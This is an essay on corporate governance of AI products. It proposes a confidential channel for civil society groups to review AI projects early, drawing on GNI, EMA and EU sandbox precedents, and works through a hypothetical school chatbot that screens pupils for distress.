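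The conditions for stopping are the hardest part to write honestly. A useful condition names something that could happen, such as "We will stop if more than a third of the applicants we interview refuse to be scored." A promise to stop "if the risks outweigh the benefits" commits the company to nothing, because the company will do the weighing. A specific condition also helps the manager, who can then present a cancelled project as a plan that worked.

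The memo leaves out algorithms, suppliers, customers' names and the launch date. Outsiders can object to a model's purpose without knowing how it works.

Partnership on AI's *Custom Guidance for Developers and Deployers Experienced with Public Engagement* recommends deciding in advance what participants can change and making time for "out of scope" discussion. The memo would list the decisions still open. If the product's purpose is not among them, the review is too late. The reviewers' form would always end with the question of whether anyone should build the product. Members of Google's roundtable usually got narrower questions and did not always go beyond them.

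### Who picks and pays the reviewers

An outside organiser would choose three or four civil society organisations for each project, much as the European Medicines Agency already picks the patients who comment on a drug company's plans. The company could reject a reviewer for working for a competitor, but not for having criticised the company. The Partnership on AI recommends including people who are openly critical of the company or of AI, and publishing the criteria for choosing participants.

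Companies would pay a yearly fee into a common fund before anyone knew which projects would be reviewed. The organiser would pay every reviewer the same rate, whatever they wrote. For each review, four reviewers working 12 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $7,200, and the organiser's work might cost another $8,000. Eighteen reviews a year would cost about $270,000. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Business Leaders* puts the usual budget for public engagement in the same range, at hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions.

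### Telling reviewers a little at a time

Before any group signs a confidentiality agreement, the organiser gives it a vague description, such as "a product for schools that concerns pupils' well-being". A group about to launch a campaign on that subject can then decline without having learned anything confidential. Groups that accept declare their interests, sign the agreement and get the memo. They have two weeks to comment, and can ask for further details if they explain why their comments depend on those details.

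The company can withhold information from reviewers, but it has to say what kind. If it didn't tell a reviewer how often a hiring model would be wrong, for example, she could write that her comments assume the model is accurate.

### A reply and a public record

Someone with the power to change or stop the project has two weeks to reply in writing, accepting or rejecting each objection and giving reasons. The team gets no more money until the reviewers receive this reply. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, has a similar rule for its members. Under its *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), a company that modifies or rejects a recommendation must explain its decision to the people who made the recommendation.

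When the product launches, the organiser publishes a summary of the memo, the comments and the reply. If the product has not launched after 18 months, the organiser publishes them anyway, unless the company shows that it is still working on the product, in which case it gets a single six-month extension. If the company has dropped the project, the published version could describe the product only by type.

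Each year, the organiser would also publish how many projects met the conditions for review, how many the company exempted, how many drew an objection to the premise, and how many the company changed or dropped afterwards. Unlike EMA's published summaries, these totals would include dropped projects, without revealing what they were.

| Part of the channel | Existing model or proposal | New in this design |
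|---|---|---|
| Automatic start | Bernstein and colleagues' suggestion about hiring | Random sample, updates after later changes |
| Memo | Stanford's ethics statement | Alternatives and conditions for stopping |
| Choice of reviewers | EMA's choice of patients, Partnership on AI's advice to include critics | Common fund |
| Staged disclosure | EMA's check of interests before it sends documents | Vague description first |
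| Written reply | Global Network Initiative's rule on rejected recommendations | No further money before the reply |
| Public record | EMA's summaries of its advice | Fixed release date, totals that include dropped projects |

### What reviewers may say, and when

The duty of confidentiality would end when the company announces the product or the record comes out, whichever happens first. Axon's ethics board had no such end point for products that never reached production.

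A time limit on confidentiality can put trade secrets at risk. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and some US courts have found that a company lost this protection by sharing information under an agreement that later expired. The memo therefore has to leave out technical secrets. If reviewers need one, they can sign a separate agreement that covers only that secret and has no end date.

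Confidentiality would not apply to reports of suspected crimes. US law already gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The agreement would state this, because a volunteer at a small charity is unlikely to know it.

It would also allow reviewers to warn of a credible risk of death or grave injury. The reviewer would tell the company and the organiser first, and could go to a regulator after two days. This exception would matter mainly once the company had begun a trial, because an idea on paper can hardly hurt anyone that quickly.

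Reviewers must also remain free to campaign on public information. A children's charity that has opposed surveillance in schools for years should not have to stop because it has read a memo about a school product. To claim a breach, the company would have to show that a statement came from the memo. The charity could protect itself by depositing a dated summary of its existing positions with the organiser. Only one person at the charity would read the memo, and that person could discuss it with up to three named colleagues. This is more discussion than EMA allows the patients it consults, but the charity still could not consult its members.

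Before the product is public, reviewers can say only that they take part in the channel. After that, they can say that the company consulted them and that they disagreed, without waiting for the organiser's summary or showing the company their statement first. The company may not use their names without their consent, or describe the product as reviewed without linking to the record. These rules would make participation washing harder. The Partnership on AI warns that civil society groups may ask for permission to publish, and that this can conflict with companies' intellectual property rules. Settling the terms beforehand at least lets both sides argue about them when no launch is at stake.

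These terms are more generous than some publication rights that evaluators have obtained from AI companies, but a charity cannot explain its objection without describing the product.

### How GNI's members share secrets

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008, after Yahoo gave the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. Its members agree on how companies should respond when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Every two to three years, an independent assessor examines each company's procedures and usually eight cases.

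Under the 2024 rules, the company picks an assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays them. The company can correct the draft report and take out confidential information, but the assessor has to state whether they saw enough information to do the job. Reviewers from the member organisations then get three weeks to read the report on a secure website, where they cannot download or print it. They question the company and the assessor at a meeting, and vote on whether the company is making a good-faith effort. The company does not vote on its own case. In exceptional circumstances, a reviewer can discuss the report orally with a few named leaders of their organisation.

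Companies seem to tolerate this. According to Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, 11 companies took part in the 2021–22 round, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of them were due to take part again in the 2024–25 round, along with six others. They would be unlikely to return if their critics regularly leaked the reports. But the assessments mostly cover past decisions, and a leak about how Microsoft answered a court order two years ago would help a competitor much less than a leak about its next product.

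The Global Network Initiative's (GNI's) optional tabletop exercises are closer to early review. A company can present a difficult current case to a committee that includes rights groups and get advice in time to use it. *GNI Releases 2024 Annual Report* also describes paid pilots in which companies consulted outsiders about human rights risks, for example in Myanmar. GNI could therefore plausibly organise the channel, although it knows more about censorship and privacy than about hiring software, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on its list for 2024–25.

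GNI has also had a problem with how cases are selected for assessment. In the first round, the companies proposed the cases themselves, from a set that only they knew. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* therefore raised doubts about the rigour of the process. Non-company members now suggest cases too, and the assessor must explain why any of their suggestions are left out. This is a clear improvement, but outsiders can suggest only cases they have heard of. The proposed channel starts automatically because nobody outside the company will have heard of an unannounced product.

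### Why EFF left

EFF, the digital rights group, was a founding member of GNI and resigned in October 2013, a few months after newspapers began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents described how the US National Security Agency obtained data from technology companies and weakened their security. The companies had received secret orders that they could not legally discuss, even confidentially with other GNI members.

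In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) acknowledged that many people in the industry disliked this secrecy. But it could no longer sign joint statements about matters it was not allowed to know about, and it doubted that even an independent audit would uncover what the government had done. It preferred to work with companies "under our own name, with our own provisos".

The first assessments, published a few months later, partly confirmed this. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) lists companies' claims of attorney-client privilege among the limits on what assessors could see. Access Now reports that the companies also withheld information as trade secrets. Some of the gaps were therefore the companies' choice and would have existed even without secret orders.

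EFF's departure is a good reason for the proposed channel to issue no joint statements. Each reviewer would sign only their own comments and could list what they had not seen. Secret orders should also matter less here than they did at GNI, because they usually concern data or systems that a company already has, and an unbuilt chatbot has no users to monitor. But the channel probably could not handle a product that a company was developing for an intelligence agency.

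### Lawsuits, patents and share prices

The most serious legal obstacle is that a written warning can become evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a confidentiality agreement does not prevent this. If a charity warns in writing that a product will hurt children, and the company builds it and a child is hurt, the family's lawyer will want that warning. Sending the warning through the company's legal department would not help much, because the privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer usually ends when the client shares them with outsiders.

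A company can reduce this risk by keeping legal advice out of the memo and taking the reply seriously. If the company answered a letter carefully and made a change because of it, the letter may even help its defence. A court can also limit who sees the documents, but it usually cannot keep them from the other side.

Legislation could go further by protecting the memo, the comments and the reply from disclosure in court, while leaving test results and ordinary emails open to the courts. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals and doctors can report errors to patient safety organisations. Courts generally cannot order anyone to hand over reports prepared for these organisations, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The patient's medical records stay available, so a hospital cannot hide an error by reporting it. The act covers health care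 providers, so an AI company would need a new law.

But full secrecy would conflict with the channel's public record. A US rule of evidence about repairs may be a better model. If someone falls on a broken step and the owner then fixes it, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove that the owner was negligent. A similar rule could stop lawyers from using a company's participation in early review, or the changes it made afterwards, as proof of fault. Unlike the patient-safety model, this rule would still let them use a warning that the company had ignored.

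The risk to patents is easier to manage. European law generally refuses a patent if the inventor made the invention public before applying, and telling one person who is free to repeat it can be enough. US law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply. Information shared in confidence does not count as public, so reviewers have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they read anything. The company should also apply for a patent before it reveals any technical detail. A memo limited to a goal such as "we want to predict which pupils are in distress" is unlikely to disclose an invention.

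Listed companies also worry about Regulation FD, a US rule under which a company that gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts must also give it to the public. Charities are not usually investors, but some campaign groups buy a few shares so that they can propose shareholder resolutions. The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Reviewers would have to declare any shares and promise not to trade. For a company the size of Google, most single ideas would not affect the share price anyway.

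Competition law matters if several companies use the same channel. At GNI, a law firm checks every assessment report for antitrust problems before members see it. The channel would handle each company separately, and reviewers would not be allowed to tell one company what another was planning.

### The EU's sandboxes

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a public authority's supervision before selling them. A company in a sandbox shows unfinished work to outsiders in confidence, so a sandbox could in principle host an early-review channel.

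Most EU countries have been slow to build regulatory sandboxes. According to a count cited in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), only Spain had one running in August 2025, and five more countries were setting theirs up. The EU's AI Act originally required one in every member state by August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the new deadline is 2 August 2027, and the EU's AI Office may set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

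Civil society has no guaranteed role. The act's introductory recital 139, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions only that authorities "could allow" civil society organisations to be involved. The European Commission's *Article 58* sets out the more detailed rules as they stood before the July amendments. It lists the organisations whose involvement sandboxes should make easier, including standards bodies, testing laboratories, start-ups and individual researchers, but not rights groups, unions or patient associations. An authority could still invite them.

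The public may learn little about what happens inside a regulatory sandbox. The authority writes an exit report at the end, but may publish it only if the company agrees (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Taking part is also voluntary. Ahern (2025), a law professor, expects that worries about confidentiality may deter companies, and that some will see little benefit because leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption that the product complies with the act.

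A national authority could try out the channel in its regulatory sandbox without waiting for a new law. It could ask each applicant for the two-page memo, invite two civil society groups to comment, and require applicants to agree when they apply that the exchange will be published. The authority would be more independent than an organiser hired by a company. But applicants to a sandbox usually already have something to test, so the authority would have to invite them earlier than usual.

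### A chatbot that looks for distress in pupils

A hypothetical company sells a homework chatbot to secondary schools. Several schools have asked whether the chatbot could also warn them about pupils in distress. The product team asks for four engineers, and the request starts a review because the product concerns children.

In its memo, the team describes the problem as schools learning too late that a pupil is in serious trouble. The chatbot will predict whether a pupil's messages resemble those that counsellors have marked as signs of distress, and will alert the school if they do. The team lists pupils, parents, teachers and counsellors as the people affected. As alternatives, it names a button for contacting the counsellor and more hours of counselling. The team will stop if counsellors cannot follow up every alert within one school day. It adds that a later version might listen to pupils'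 voices.

The organiser gives the vague description to a mental health charity, a teachers' union, an organisation run by young people and a digital rights group. The rights group declines because it is about to campaign for a law on surveillance in schools, so another rights group takes its place.

They ask how often the chatbot would be wrong. The team hopes to catch 80 percent of pupils in serious distress each month and to flag 5 percent of the others by mistake. In a school of 1,000 pupils, of whom 20 are in serious distress, this means 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alerts would be right. If the school's counsellor has time for 40 extra conversations a month, the plan already meets the company's own condition for stopping, before anyone has written any code.

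The charity still supports the project because some pupils will tell a chatbot what they would not tell an adult, and it thinks that helping 16 pupils is worth a good deal of inconvenience. The union wants to know who answers an alert on a Saturday night, and who gets the blame if nobody does. The young people's group expects pupils to stop confiding in the chatbot as soon as they learn that it reports them. It also describes a pupil whose parents would learn that their child is gay from a phone call made out of concern. The rights group objects to any monitoring of pupils' state of mind, because a pupil who asks for help with algebra has not agreed to it, and a more accurate model would only make the monitoring more effective. It also points out that the AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons.

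The head of product, who can cancel the project, replies two weeks later. She drops the voice feature and the routine alerts. When a message suggests distress, the chatbot will instead show the pupil how to reach the counsellor or a helpline, and offer to help write the first message, which the pupil can decide whether to send. If the chatbot is mistaken, the pupil may be briefly irritated but won't have to meet with a worried adult. If a pupil writes that they intend to kill themselves that night, the chatbot will still alert a trained person. She rejects the rights group's view that the chatbot should not look for distress at all, because she thinks ignoring such a message would be worse.

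The review has taken about five weeks, including a week to find the reviewers, and has changed the system's purpose from telling schools which pupils are in trouble to helping pupils ask for help. The rights group still objects to the emergency alerts, and publishes its objection on the day the product launches nine months later.

A real head of product might ignore all of this and keep the routine alerts, and the reviewers could not stop her. But at launch, schools could read that a young people's group expected pupils to fall silent, and that three out of four alerts would probably be false. A head teacher who has read this may not buy the product. The record would have much less effect on an app that teenagers download themselves, because hardly any of them would look it up.

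### Would secrecy buy silence?

A group that reads a memo may learn about a harmful product and be unable to warn anyone for a year and a half, though without the channel it would not have known about the product at all. A company that consulted every group that understands a subject could also keep the best-informed critics quiet while legislators are debating it. Even with the right to campaign on public information, a cautious charity might say less than it is entitled to, for fear of legal threats.

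The organiser could limit this by never inviting more than half of the groups active on a subject. The agreement could also rule out financial penalties for anything but a deliberate leak. With those protections and a fixed end date, signing seems reasonable for most groups, though it would not be under an agreement like the Axon board's. Some groups will refuse on any terms, as several civil rights groups did with Axon, and the public needs organisations that have not signed such an agreement.

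### Captured reviewers

Reviewers who meet the same managers every few months may become less critical because they like the managers, want to keep the fee, or enjoy being well informed. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) bars people who assess a company from taking a job there for the next 12 months. The channel could apply the same rule to reviewers, limit each group's participation to three years, and publish how much each group earned. A small charity should not get more than, say, a tenth of its income from these reviews.

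The organiser could also look for capture by giving some memos to both experienced and new reviewers. If the newcomers objected to 30 percent of the premises and the veterans to only 10 percent, the veterans might have grown too friendly, or they might have learned which fears seldom come true. The organiser would have to read the comments to tell which.

### Leaks

A company should judge the risk of leaks from outside reviewers by how much it adds to the risk from its own employees. Suppose 100 employees know about a project, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent. Adding five outsiders who are each ten times as likely to leak raises it to about 14 percent. Over dozens of projects, a leak from a reviewer becomes likely, so a company should write each memo on the assumption that a journalist may read it.

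Keeping the memo short also limits the damage from a leak. A leaked memo about the school chatbot would be embarrassing, but it would not let a competitor build it. For some projects, though, the idea itself is the secret, and competitors could copy it within weeks of learning it. A company could reasonably ask to delay the review of such a project until it has filed for a patent or built a first version. The yearly totals would include each delay, so outsiders could see whether delays were becoming routine.

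### Whether only a legal duty would work

A voluntary channel will attract companies that expect to do well in it. Starting reviews automatically prevents a manager from hiding one awkward project, but a company can still stay out altogether or leave after its first bad year. Reviewers can resign in protest, but a company that leaves also escapes their objections. The critics are right that without a duty to take part, or a large customer that insists on review, many of the most contestable projects will never reach civil society.

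A law could require the memo, the review and the reply for products in certain fields without giving outsiders a veto over the company's decision. Lawmakers would have to define when a project begins, and some companies would call their projects "explorations" to avoid the requirement. Others would have their lawyers write memos with no useful information, and a regulator would find it much harder to fine a company for such a memo than for failing to submit one.

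A voluntary trial would be useful even to people who think early review must be required by law. To write such a law, a legislature would need to know how long a review takes, what it costs, how often reviewers leak and what a useful memo looks like, and nobody knows this yet. A trial could help answer these questions, though it could not show how an unwilling company would behave.
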